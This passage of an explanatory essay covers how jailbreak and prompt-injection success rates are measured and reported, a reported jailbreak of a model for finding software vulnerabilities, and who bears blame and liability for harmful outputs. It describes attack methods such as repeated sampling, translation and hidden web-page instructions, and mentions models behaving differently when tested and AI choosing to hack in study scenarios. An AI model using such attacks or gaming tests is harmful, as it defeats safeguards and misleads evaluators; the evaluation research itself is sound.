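| Rephrasing it persuasively | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

The translation attack ranked first of the eight attacks when scored by the keyword search or the classifier, and last when scored by Qwen3. Of the 50 final replies checked from one model, 31 merely translated the request back into English. Those replies contained no refusal phrase but gave no help.

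No judge was consistently the strictest of the three. The classifier found far more successes than Qwen3 for translation and far fewer for the other two attacks. Nobody had checked either judge against independent human labels, so the disagreement alone doesn't show which was wrong. The experiment used three small models, 50 requests and a single run, so it is weak evidence about which attack works best, but it is good evidence that the answer can depend on the judge.

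### How the number of attempts changes the ranking

The same researchers reversed the ranking of two attacks on the model Vicuna by changing how many replies each could use. The rewriting attack, which repeatedly rephrases a request, succeeded on 64% of requests when it could use up to 25 replies from five separate searches. DeepInception succeeded on 32% with one reply per request. When both attacks could use up to five replies, rewriting fell to 16% and DeepInception rose to 66%. This change also cut rewriting from five searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

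*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, requires the rates to estimate quantities worth comparing. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail this condition, however many patients it enrolled. The second, measurement validity, requires the requests and the judge to measure what the tester intended.

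Their main example of incoherence is an earlier comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B. Generation Exploitation, which varies the sampling settings, had a success rate of 89%. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which adds an optimised string of characters to the request, had a success rate of 31%. But the comparison in effect counted Generation Exploitation as successful if any of 392 replies was harmful, while it judged Greedy Coordinate Gradient on one reply. An attack with a 1% chance of success per reply would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent replies.

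Simple repetition can do nearly as well as an elaborate jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, at a temperature of 2.0, and got at least one apparent success on 83% of them. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study scored 88% on the same model, with a slightly different judge. For a fair comparison, an attack that gets 50 attempts should therefore be measured against 50 repeats of the plain request, but the earlier study used a single attempt.

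In a related experiment, raising the temperature left the success rate for a single reply near 20%, except at the highest settings, but increased the success rate over 49 replies. At higher temperatures, some requests that had almost never worked began to work occasionally, and a small chance of success per reply adds up to a large chance over many replies.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* tested Llama 2 7B on plain requests, with one reply to each and with 100. With one reply, no judge found any success. With 100, the success rate was 100% according to the keyword search, 80% according to the classifier, 50% according to Qwen3 and about 42% according to an informal check by hand. Repetition did produce harmful replies, but the keyword search more than doubled the apparent number of requests that led to them.

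### How repetition magnifies judge error

A safety test can mislead if its requests are not actually harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a public set of 160 supposedly forbidden requests and found one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that only one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered. A high success rate on such requests doesn't show that a model is unsafe.

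Judges can also make different errors on different models. For a single attempt, the expected result is

measured rate = *h* × true rate + *f* × (1 − true rate)

where *h* is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags and *f* is the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. Suppose two models both give harmful replies half the time. The judge flags 76% of the harmful and 16% of the harmless replies from one model, and 90% and 30% from the other. It is right 80% of the time on each, but it reports a success rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other. This happens in practice too. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two judges often mistook a safe style of reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error they rarely made with other models.

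Repeated attempts make false alarms much more serious, because one false alarm is enough to count the whole request as a success. The next table shows the share of requests that would get at least one false alarm if every reply were harmless and the judge's errors were independent.

| Harmless replies wrongly flagged | 1 attempt | 50 attempts | 500 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
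| 1% | 1% | 39% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 22% | 92% | Almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.5% | 5% | 63% |

A judge that wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless replies would look excellent in an ordinary accuracy check. But in a test with 500 attempts per request, it would count 92% of requests as having succeeded at least once, even if the model never gave a harmful reply. Keeping that figure below 5% would require a judge that wrongly flags no more than about one harmless reply in 10,000. Confirming such a low error rate with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 harmless replies, with none wrongly flagged.

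False alarms do less damage if they cluster on a few requests. Suppose they all came from one request in ten, perhaps because replies on those subjects contain alarming words. The same average error rate of 0.5% would then produce false successes on only about 10% of requests. The judge's average accuracy is the same in both cases, so a tester needs to see how the errors are spread over requests.

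Harmful replies that the judge misses matter less in a long test, because it has to catch only one per request. If a judge had an independent one-in-five chance of missing each harmful reply, it would miss five out of five only 0.03% of the time. Long tests with an unchecked judge are therefore more likely to exaggerate the success rate than to understate it. Checking every flagged reply by hand, as Hughes and colleagues did, guards against exaggeration and takes far less work than reading all the replies.

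### Matching the test to the question

A test with a perfect judge can still answer the wrong question. Someone worried about accidents needs different prompts from someone worried about terrorists.

| What the tester wants to know | Suitable test | What the result shows about the model |
|---|---|---|
| How often ordinary users receive harmful outputs | Random sample of realistic prompts, with replies sampled as in normal use | Average probability of harm in ordinary use |
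| What a certain kind of attacker could obtain | That attacker's methods and a fixed number of attempts | Probability of a harmful output within that budget |
| Whether anyone can break the safeguard | Search for the worst prompt, with as much skill as possible | If the search succeeds, that *d*(*x*) is above zero for at least one prompt |

Popular safety tests are a poor guide to ordinary use. Kaur compared the prompts in HarmBench and AdvBench, a similar public set, with 9,089 real user queries. On a common measure of text similarity, the test prompts scored about 0.18 with one another but only 0.06 with the real queries. A model could pass both tests and still fail on the kinds of prompt they leave out. Ordinary queries are also a poor guide to attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic.

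Many test prompts are variations on one template, so they tend to succeed or fail together and provide less information than the same number of independent prompts. In one of Kaur's examples, prompts come in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, so 500 prompts provide only about as much information as 147 independent ones.

Whether a single harmful reply should raise concern about a model depends on how common harmful replies were expected to be. Kaur compares two hypotheses about a model's harm rate, one twice as high as the other, and calculates how strongly a test of 520 prompts favours either.

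| Harm rates compared | No harmful replies in 520 | One harmful reply in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 0.5% | Favours the lower rate 14 to 1 | Favours the lower rate 7 to 1 |
| 0.1% or 0.05% | Favours the lower rate 1.3 to 1 | Favours the higher rate 1.5 to 1 |
| 0.001% or 0.0005% | Almost no evidence | Favours the higher rate 2 to 1 |

If 1% of replies were harmful, a tester would expect about five in a test of about 500 replies, so finding only one is reassuring. If the rate were very low, a test of this size would almost always find none, so the tester would learn much only from finding one.

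A fixed-budget test needs to use the methods of the attackers the developer is concerned about, because the result applies only to the methods tested. A developer who tests only plain repetition can't use the result to predict what a skilled person would obtain in the same number of attempts. Results at several budgets are more useful than a result at one, because readers can look up the budget that concerns them.

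The hardest result to interpret is a skilled search that finds nothing. Kaur argues that its value depends on how often the same search would succeed against an unsafe model and against an acceptably safe one. If the search would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, its failure favours safety by 9 to 1. About 4,400 harmless replies would provide the same evidence if unsafe models gave harmful replies 0.1% of the time and safe ones 0.05%. A high attack success rate doesn't make an attack a good test, because if the search would also break 85% of safe models, its failure favours safety by only 1.5 to 1.

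To estimate these chances, a tester can run the search on a model already known to be vulnerable. Developers often build such models, but Kaur found that they almost never report the results. The comparison could also mislead if the model under test detects the test and behaves differently. An expert who sends 100 prompts, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial of the search rather than 100. Only a new search from the beginning, with a different expert or random seed, counts as another trial.

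### What system cards report

Developers publish their own safety test results in system cards, documents that accompany a new model. Anthropic's recent cards include attack success rates after different numbers of attempts, mainly for prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or file that the model will read, so someone other than the user can cause the harmful output.

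The figures below come from two articles in The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and from VentureBeat's coverage of the Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 cards.

| Model | Setting | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's test with strong attacks | 4.7% at 1 attempt, 33.6% at 10, 63% at 100 |
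| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no extra safeguards | 0% at 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no extra safeguards | 17.8% at 1 attempt, 78.6% at 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 57.1% at 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 7.03% at 1 attempt, 2.09% with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 2.0% at 15 attempts |
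| Claude Opus 5 | Browser | 0% across 129 scenarios |

Opus 4.6 looks invulnerable in one setting and easy to hijack in another, so taking one number from each row can mislead. The 78.6% for Opus 4.6 and the 63% for Opus 4.5 don't show that the newer model was less safe, because the settings and numbers of attempts differ. Gray Swan's general test provides a sounder comparison between models. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 5.5% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 2.0% of the time on Opus 5.

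Reporting success rates for several attempt counts can also help show whether some targets are harder than others, which a single-attempt rate would hide. If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had the same independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 99% of the time. The measured rate was 63%, which suggests that some of the test's targets were much harder than others. The same pattern slows the rise in success rates in Best-of-N tests.

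No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in the browser, which is a strong result, but 129 scenarios are few. If they are a fair sample, attacks could still succeed in up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios. Results also depend on the product. In its system card for Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model handled harmful requests better on the Claude website, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, than through the programming interface without a system prompt.

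OpenAI and Google have published less of this detail. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 gave no rates by number of attempts, and Google's card for Gemini 3 gave no absolute rates. Without an absolute rate, a claimed improvement could mean a fall from 80% to 40% or from 0.2% to 0.1%.

Even detailed cards can leave out figures that readers need. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from leading developers and found only one result that gave exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. Anthropic's card for Claude 2, for example, describes a test in which researchers sampled five replies to each of 328 prompts. For four prompts, they rated at least one reply worse than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of the prompts, but users receive replies, and readers can't calculate the share of the 1,640 replies that were harmful without knowing how many harmful replies each of those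 four prompts produced.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, developers testing a model that could pose systemic risks should match the elicitation skills of the people who might realistically misuse it. The tests should also match the expected conditions of use, including the tools available to the model, and reduce the chance that the model hides what it can do. The code sets a standard for how strong a test should be but doesn't fix a number of attempts, so two developers could both follow it and publish success rates that can't be compared.

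### The restriction of Claude Fable 5

The June 2026 restriction of Claude Fable 5 raises the question of what a single reported jailbreak can justify. On June 12, three days after the release, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the restriction on June 30. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) confirms the main events.

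The technical details come mostly from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in how people judged the jailbreak. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon researchers prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, describes the method as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The statement mentions the vulnerabilities, which it calls minor and already known, but not the exploit code.

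If the report was accurate, at least one prompt could get past Fable 5's safeguards. This added little, because Anthropic had already acknowledged at launch that narrow jailbreaks were likely. The report was much weaker evidence of how often the method worked, because neither of Anthropic's accounts gives the number of attempts. Finding flaws in particular code also did not show that the method would unlock other kinds of attack.

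Anthropic then tested whether the jailbreak had given anyone a new ability. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. This is good evidence that the outputs in the report added little to the danger, but weaker evidence that the jailbreak itself was harmless, because it might have found harder flaws in other code. To test that, researchers would have to try the jailbreak on vulnerabilities that the weaker models miss.

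Evidence too weak to estimate a rate can still justify a pause if the possible harm is large enough. Under Kaur's rule, a regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay should allow the release only if the odds that the model is safe are at least 100 to 1. By this rule, a short suspension to find out how broad a jailbreak is could be reasonable even if the jailbreak later proved minor. A permanent recall on the same evidence would be harder to defend. Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak could be found in any current model, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases.

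The content of a harmful output can matter more than how often the model produces it. In its draft severity scale, Anthropic accepts that a single output can justify a response, even if the jailbreak that produced it is narrow or unreliable. Its example is a new, hard-to-find and critical vulnerability in widely used software. An attacker who has such an output can use it, however unlikely the model was to produce it. Known, minor vulnerabilities don't meet that standard.

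Readers also need to know the number of attempts to interpret the repair's success rate. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests. If 1% of varied, independent attempts still got through, 100 attempts would probably produce at least one success. Anthropic adds that the replies in the remaining cases may not be detailed enough to help an attacker, so the 99% can't be converted directly into a rate of harmful outputs.

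Anthropic later changed what it wanted its models to refuse. It states in the system card for Fable 5.1 that the model will allow users at all levels of access to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Much of what counted as a jailbreak in June would therefore be permitted use of the newer model. If a developer removes an output from the list of things to refuse, the jailbreak success rate can fall without any change in what the model writes.

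This gives the developer a lot of control over the result. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out that developers grade the severity of jailbreaks themselves, often by unpublished criteria, and have a reason to understate it. They call for published criteria and an independent body to apply them. Gleave has an interest too, since he runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. But another dispute over Fable 5 illustrates the problem. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of what he said was a successful jailbreak. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the screenshots did not show one, because a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help. Outsiders can't settle such a dispute unless both sides have agreed beforehand on what counts as a success.

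### What a report should state

The failures above suggest a minimum for any report of a safety test:

- What counted as a success, and under which version of the developer's policy. Finding vulnerabilities in code was a jailbreak of Fable 5 but is permitted on Fable 5.1.
- The judge's error rates, separately for each model and attack. One attack scored 96.0% with one judge and 2.7% with another.
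- Whether people checked the flagged replies. Over 500 attempts, a 0.5% error rate can make a harmless model appear to fail on 92% of requests.
- The results at several numbers of attempts, and how many separate searches produced them. Changing both reversed the order of DeepInception and rewriting.
- The result of repeating the plain request equally often. On Llama 2 7B, 50 repeats did almost as well as the best of 17 jailbreak methods.
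- Where the prompts came from and whose behaviour they represent. Public test prompts have little in common with ordinary queries.
- Exact counts of prompts, replies and harmful replies. Without them, nobody can work out how often Claude 2 gave a harmful reply in Anthropic's test.
- The product, system prompt and safeguards tested. Safeguards lowered the success rate on Opus 4.6 from 78.6% to 57.1%.
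- After a search that found nothing, how often the same search breaks a model known to be vulnerable. A method that breaks safe and unsafe models equally often provides no evidence when it fails.
- After a single success, how many attempts it took, whether anyone reproduced it, and whether weaker models can produce the same output. In the Fable 5 case, the public learned the answer to the last of these only after the government had acted.

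## Blame when a user sought the output or chance decided it

A safety test can't settle who deserves blame for a harmful output. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, starts from two conditions philosophers commonly set for responsibility: the person's action caused the outcome, and the person had some awareness of the action's possible moral consequences. On most accounts, the person must also have had control over the action, and intending a harm is more blameworthy than causing it carelessly.

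When harm is unintended, psychologists also ask whether the person had an obligation to prevent it and whether they were able to. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether people reason this way by asking 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of harm involving AI. When a participant's answers ranked one party above another on these questions, the participant assigned that party at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons. Shuffling the shares of fault at random would have given about 58%.

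### Four users

An attacker who sends a request 10,000 times meets all the conditions. Chance is a poor excuse, because so many attempts make a success likely even when each one is unlikely to work. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that a user who jailbreaks a model to commit a crime would be criminally liable, though perhaps not for a larger or unrelated crime that the AI added on its own. The developer and deployer can still deserve blame. Researchers published Best-of-N jailbreaking in 2024, so the method is foreseeable, and a deployer can easily notice thousands of nearly identical requests from one account.

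A user who asks a forbidden question once out of curiosity, expecting a refusal, has almost no control over the reply. Asking may deserve mild criticism, but any more serious blame depends on what the user does with the answer. The developer has a weaker defence here than in the attacker's case, because the main purpose of refusal training is to make the model refuse plain requests.

The hardest user to judge is a distressed one who keeps returning to a dangerous subject for hours. Each message becomes part of the context, so the probability of a harmful reply may rise even though the user isn't trying to get past anything. The log can look much like an attacker's, with many refusals followed by a success, so the number of attempts is weak evidence of intent unless someone also reads the messages. Observers may still judge such a user harshly. In interviews for *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*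 (2025), people often faulted the human in a bad exchange with an AI for not ending it. "You can always just walk away," one said, but a person in crisis may lack that degree of control. A company with many millions of users can foresee that some will be in crisis, and it can program its service to respond differently when a conversation shows signs of it.

A user may also receive a harmful output without asking for one. *AI and Responsibility* (Kiener, 2024) mentions a case in which Amazon's Alexa told a ten-year-old girl to touch a live plug with a penny. The child deserves no blame, and how much the developer or the deployer deserves depends on which of them could have foreseen and prevented the reply. If someone hid instructions in a web page that the model read, that person may deserve the most blame.

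### Two users and one answer

Suppose two people with the same malicious purpose each send the same prompt once. Through random sampling, one gets a refusal and the other gets usable instructions, so nothing either person did or thought explains the difference.

Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made this problem, known as moral luck, famous in the 1970s. One of Nagel's examples is a drunk driver whose car swerves onto the pavement. People regard the driver as reckless if the pavement is empty, but judge the driver far more severely if the car kills a pedestrian, although the driver had no control over whether anyone was there.

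Talbert (2024) argues in *Blameworthiness and Causal Outcomes* that the outcome makes no difference to blame. People are blameworthy when it is fitting to resent them, and resentment is fitting when they have shown others less regard than they owe them. A bad outcome can draw attention to that disregard but doesn't add to it. On this view, the two users are equally blameworthy. An attacker who fails 10,000 times may even be more blameworthy than one who succeeds at the first attempt, since persistence can show a more determined will to do harm.

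The case for a difference starts from people's obligations after causing harm. Williams described a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel a regret that a bystander would not, and most people would think badly of him if he felt nothing. Kiener argues that because the driver caused a kind of harm that drivers must guard against, the child's family can demand that he answer for it, if only by explaining that he took proper care. Criminal law also often punishes an attempt less than a completed crime.

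These points show that outcomes matter, but not that the lucky user was any less malicious. Talbert accepts that someone who knowingly causes harm may acquire a duty to compensate the victim without deserving extra blame. That seems to describe the two users better. The one who received the instructions has new duties, such as not using or sharing them, and will deserve more blame for breaking those duties. Until then, the two users differ only in which output was sampled. This assumes they had the same purpose, which an identical prompt doesn't establish.

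### Whether a developer can plead luck

In the earlier example of a service with 12 billion conversations a week, a rate of one in a million led to 12,000 harmful outputs. If the conversations are independent, the weekly total will rarely differ from that figure by more than 3%, so chance decides who receives the harmful outputs but has almost no effect on how many there are. A developer who knew the rate can therefore blame bad luck for a particular user receiving a harmful output, but not for the scale of the harm.

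A small deployer with 1,000 conversations a week would have about a 5% chance of seeing at least one such output in a year, so a single case would be unlucky. On Talbert's view, though, two small deployers that took the same unreasonable risk deserve the same blame, even if only one of them had an incident.

Knowing the rate does not by itself make a developer blameworthy, since makers of cars and medicines also know that their products will harm some people. Blame depends on whether the developer could have lowered the rate without unreasonable drawbacks, including refusing too many harmless requests. A developer who took every reasonable precaution would be in the lorry driver's position and, on Kiener's account, would still owe the injured user an explanation.

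A developer who never measured the rate is still to blame for that neglect, even if a test would have found nothing. A test of 1,000 conversations would almost certainly miss a one-in-a-million fault, but that doesn't excuse skipping it. This follows from Talbert's reasoning about a similar case, which Carolina Sartorio adapted from earlier work. A man sees a child drowning and decides not to help, unaware that sharks would have stopped him from reaching the child. Sartorio concludes that he isn't responsible for failing to save the child. Talbert replies that solving this causal puzzle doesn't help anyone judge how much blame the man deserves, because he was equally indifferent with or without the sharks.

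### Whether blame is a fixed sum

The philosopher Alex Kaiserman argues that how responsible a person is for an outcome depends only on facts about the person, the outcome and the relation between them. On that view, a developer can't argue that it deserves less blame just because an attacker deserves more. Kaiserman calls this kind of reasoning the pie fallacy, because it treats responsibility as a pie of fixed size.

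Kiener defends the same position with the example of two assassins who shoot a victim at the same moment, each shot being enough to kill. Each assassin is fully, though not solely, responsible for the death. If responsibility were a fixed amount divided between them, each would bear only half, and a killer could reduce his share by recruiting accomplices.

A jailbreak usually has a different structure. In the earlier example of a weak model and a crafted prompt, at least 958 of every 1,000 harmful outputs needed both. This is like a case where two assassins shoot a victim who would have survived either bullet alone. Kaiserman holds that each assassin is then less responsible than a lone killer would be, because each only contributed to the death. A developer could use this argument as a partial defence. But the defence depends on the developer's own causal role, so it would be just as strong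 if a corrupted file had produced the same prompt and there were no attacker to blame.

Others dispute how a causal role affects responsibility:

- Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs (2024), in *Graded causation and moral responsibility*, also reject the pie, but tie responsibility to how close each cause came to being sufficient. If ten units of a chemical will kill the fish in a river, a company that dumps nine is more responsible than one that dumps the tenth, although the fish would have survived without either company's share.
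- Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern hold that other people's involvement can dilute responsibility. They count the number of changes *N* needed before the outcome would depend on one person, and set that person's degree of responsibility at 1/(*N* + 1). A voter on the winning side has a degree of 1 in a 6–5 vote. In an 11–0 vote, five others would have to switch before one vote mattered, so the degree is 1/6.
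- Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, deny that causation comes in degrees at all. They argue that blame can follow other quantities, such as how much pollution each company caused.

Kiener adds that the two assassins whose bullets were both needed could even be more responsible than the two whose bullets were each enough. If causing a death means making a difference to whether it happens, only the assassins in the first pair caused it.

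None of these positions supports the developer's argument. Even Chockler and Halpern's degrees don't add up to a fixed total, because the six winning voters' degrees total 6, while the eleven voters' total less than 2. Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs also suggest another reason blame may feel diluted in a group, which is that behaving well is harder when everyone behaves badly, and this may partly excuse each person. That could help a developer whose competitors all release equally weak models, but an attacker's malice doesn't excuse the developer in this way. Unlike blame, a victim's financial loss is a fixed amount, which courts that compare fault have to divide.

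### Red-teaming and entrapment

The complaint that testers pushed a model into misbehaving resembles the legal defence of entrapment. In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Nebraska farmer who had ordered illegal pornography by post. Government agents had written to him for 26 months before he placed the order, mostly in the name of invented organisations. The Court ruled that prosecutors must prove the accused was already disposed to commit the crime before the government first approached him. He had earlier bought similar magazines while they were legal, but the Court found that this did not prove he was willing to break the law.

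The comparison with entrapment separates two things that a single success rate mixes together. A model's rate of harmful output on plain requests corresponds to predisposition, and the increase in that rate under pressure corresponds to inducement. By that standard, the heavily revised blackmail scenarios provided little evidence about predisposition. Some US states instead consider whether the government's methods would have led an ordinarily law-abiding person to offend. Kaur similarly asks whether the same attack would also break an acceptably safe model.

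The comparison to entrapment fails as a reason to dismiss a test result. Courts allow the entrapment defence because it's unfair for the state to punish a person for a crime the state created. Nobody is punished when a model is tested, and testers often use strong inducement to find out what it can make the model produce, since real attackers will use it too. In US law, the defence also covers only inducement by the government, so a thief can't use it if a friend talked them into stealing.

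Testers also have an advantage over courts. Nobody could return Jacobson to his state of mind before the first letter, but however much pressure a tester has put on a model, they can open a new conversation with the same weights and measure its response to a plain request. Fairness does matter when a regulator restricts a product because of a test. The restriction harms the developer, who can reasonably ask whether any real attacker would go to the same lengths.

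### How people assign blame

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked British and American participants to rate the blame of a human and an AI whose actions led to the hacking of bank accounts, each on a separate scale from 0 to 100. The table combines two studies with about 160 people each. The effect size is the average gap between a participant's two ratings divided by the standard deviation of those gaps, and 0.5 is conventionally a medium effect.

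| Scenario | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| User tells the AI to hack accounts | 87 | 47 | 0.96 |
| User asks for money, AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 | 0.48 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 | 0.44 |
| AI tells a human to hack accounts | 87 | 57 | 0.73 |
| AI asks for money, human decides to hack | 94 | 25 | 1.80 |

The first row resembles the attacker, and the second resembles the user who asks for nothing harmful. Participants clearly distinguished the two, but they still gave the innocent user a blame rating of 50. They also judged humans more harshly than AI systems for the same conduct, giving a human who decided to hack a 94 and an AI that made the same decision a 74.

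Carro and Lagnado then told a new group that the AI's developer had either ignored a warning from a security test or skipped the test. Ratings of the user fell, and fell significantly when the user had asked only for money, while ratings of the AI barely changed. The user in that version had also left the AI unsupervised, which should, if anything, have raised the user's blame. In another study, describing the AI as two components (a language model and a tool that carried out its plans) cut the innocent user's blame from 50 to 28.

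People therefore seem to treat blame partly as a fixed sum, even when they can rate each party on a separate scale. This isn't necessarily a fallacy, because learning that a developer skipped a security test may reasonably suggest that the user had less chance of foreseeing the harm. The effect of splitting the AI in two is harder to justify this way, though that effect comes from comparing groups recruited for different studies.

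Nguyen and colleagues made their mock jurors divide 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI. About 36% of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI isn't a legal person and asked everyone to divide the fault again without it. Three participants had begun with the same division, and each revised it differently:

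| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original division | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First participant | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second participant | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third participant | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first moved all the AI's fault to the deployer, the second raised everyone's share in proportion, and the third raised the victim's and the user's shares and reduced the deployer's. In 73% of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, the victim or the user received part of its fault. Much of this follows from the format, because the AI's share had to be reassigned to the other parties. The stronger evidence is the 27% of judgments in which the victim or the user took on more fault than a proportional increase would explain.

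Studies disagree about whether describing AI in human terms protects companies from blame. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025) reports that people held companies less responsible for an AI's mistakes when the wording presented the AI as an agent. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, found moderate evidence against such an effect on how 718 Americans ranked developers relative to users and AI systems. Their participants read general articles about AI and then judged separate incidents, so the study doesn't rule out an effect from how the incident itself is described.

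The results also depend on who else participants can blame. In *The Double Standard of Ownership* (2025), participants never blamed property that could act for itself more than they blamed its owner, whereas Carro and Lagnado's participants often blamed an AI more than its user. A user of a hosted model isn't its owner, which may explain part of the difference. Neither Carro and Lagnado nor Nguyen and colleagues compared a user who got a harmful output on the first attempt with one who needed thousands, so their experiments don't show how persistence or luck affects people's judgments.

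### Blaming the model itself

Some of the mock jurors thought the AI was independent enough to deserve a share of the fault. A model that can weigh reasons and refuse a request seems to meet part of the control condition. Another juror objected that an AI can delete files only if its deployer's settings allow it. On Talbert's account, a model could deserve blame only if it were capable of disregard for other people, and it is an open question whether any current model has such attitudes. Kiener's account requires someone who can give the reasons they acted on. A model can write a justification on request, but that justification may not describe what produced the output. Even if a model did deserve blame, the developer would not deserve any less, because responsibility is not a fixed sum.

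## Liability rules for developers, deployers and users

When a harmful output leads to a loss, courts must decide who pays. Most of these claims fall under tort law, which requires people to compensate those they wrongfully harm. The claimant usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Product liability, the part of tort law that deals with defective goods, often requires no proof of carelessness.

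An invented case shows how the main rules work in English-speaking countries, though the details vary. A hardware retailer offers customers a chatbot built on the weak model from the earlier example. A man sends it the crafted prompt, gets instructions for starting a fire that would look accidental, and burns down his neighbour's house, causing a $500,000 loss. The neighbour sues the man, the retailer that deployed the chatbot and the developer that trained the model.

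### Causing the harm

Courts normally begin by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's wrongful conduct, which is called the but-for test. In a civil case, the claimant has to show a probability above one half that the harm would not have happened otherwise.

Training a language model isn't in itself "wrongful", so the neighbour must compare the weak model with the one that reasonable care would have produced. If that is the robust model, the probability that the output would not have occurred without the weak model is at least 0.96, as calculated earlier, which is easily enough. But if reasonable care would only have cut the crafted prompt's success rate from 0.5 to 0.3, the probability could be as low as 1 − 0.3/0.5 = 0.4, and the success rates alone would not prove the claim.

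The fire must also have depended on the output. If the man had a 60% chance of finding equally good instructions elsewhere, the probability that the fire depended on the weak model falls to about 0.38 (0.4 × 0.96), and the claim against the developer fails. In a lawsuit, Anthropic's finding that weaker models could write the same exploit code as Fable 5 would be evidence that the harmful output was available elsewhere.

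Chance makes little difference here, because a harm can have many but-for causes, and counting the random draw as one of them doesn't rule out the others.

The test fails when each of two causes was enough to produce the harm. In the textbook example, two carelessly started fires merge and destroy a house that either would have destroyed alone, so neither fire passes the test. Many American courts then ask whether each was a substantial factor in the harm. If the man had received the same instructions from two chatbots on the same evening, the substantial-factor test could let the neighbour sue both developers. But "substantial" has no agreed measure, so a court can let its judgment about responsibility affect its answer to a question of fact. Wright and Puppe (2016) argue that ambiguous causal language makes the factual question harder to identify and analyse.

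### When a user's crime lets the developer off

A defendant who caused the harm may still escape liability if someone's later act broke the chain of causation. Abrams (2023), in *Relative Proximity and Proximate Causation*, argues that a person looking for a responsible party works backwards from the injury and stops on reaching causes sufficient to absorb the responsibility. On this view, distance from the harm is not what breaks the chain. Here the search reaches the arsonist first, and because his act was deliberate and criminal, a court could stop there without considering the retailer or the developer.

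This is close to the fixed-sum view of blame, which several philosophers reject, but a rule about who pays may need a stopping point that a theory of blame doesn't need.

The main exception applies when the defendant had a duty to guard against the very act that occurred. A hotel that leaves its guests' doors unlocked can't avoid liability by blaming a burglar, because the doors should have been locked to keep burglars out. Developers train models to refuse partly because some users are malicious, so the neighbour has a good argument that arson was one of the risks the developer had a duty to guard against. The developer might reply that a general-purpose model, like a library, exists to provide information rather than to prevent crime.

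Product liability raises a similar issue because manufacturers must allow for foreseeable misuse, such as standing on a chair. Whether a jailbreak is foreseeable depends largely on its history. FAR.AI found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on a later one, and a developer would struggle to argue that this was unforeseeable. A technique that takes experts weeks to discover is harder to foresee in detail, but courts usually ask only whether the defendant could foresee the general kind of harm. The retailer knows less about the model, so its position depends more on what the developer told it and what it could see in its own logs.

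### Dividing the loss

Under comparative fault, the judge or jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault. Suppose the jury assigns 70% to the arsonist, 20% to the developer and 10% to the retailer, and the arsonist has no money. How much the developer and retailer must pay then depends on how the jurisdiction treats a share that nobody can collect.

| Rule | Developer pays | Retailer pays | Neighbour bears |
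|---|---|---|---|
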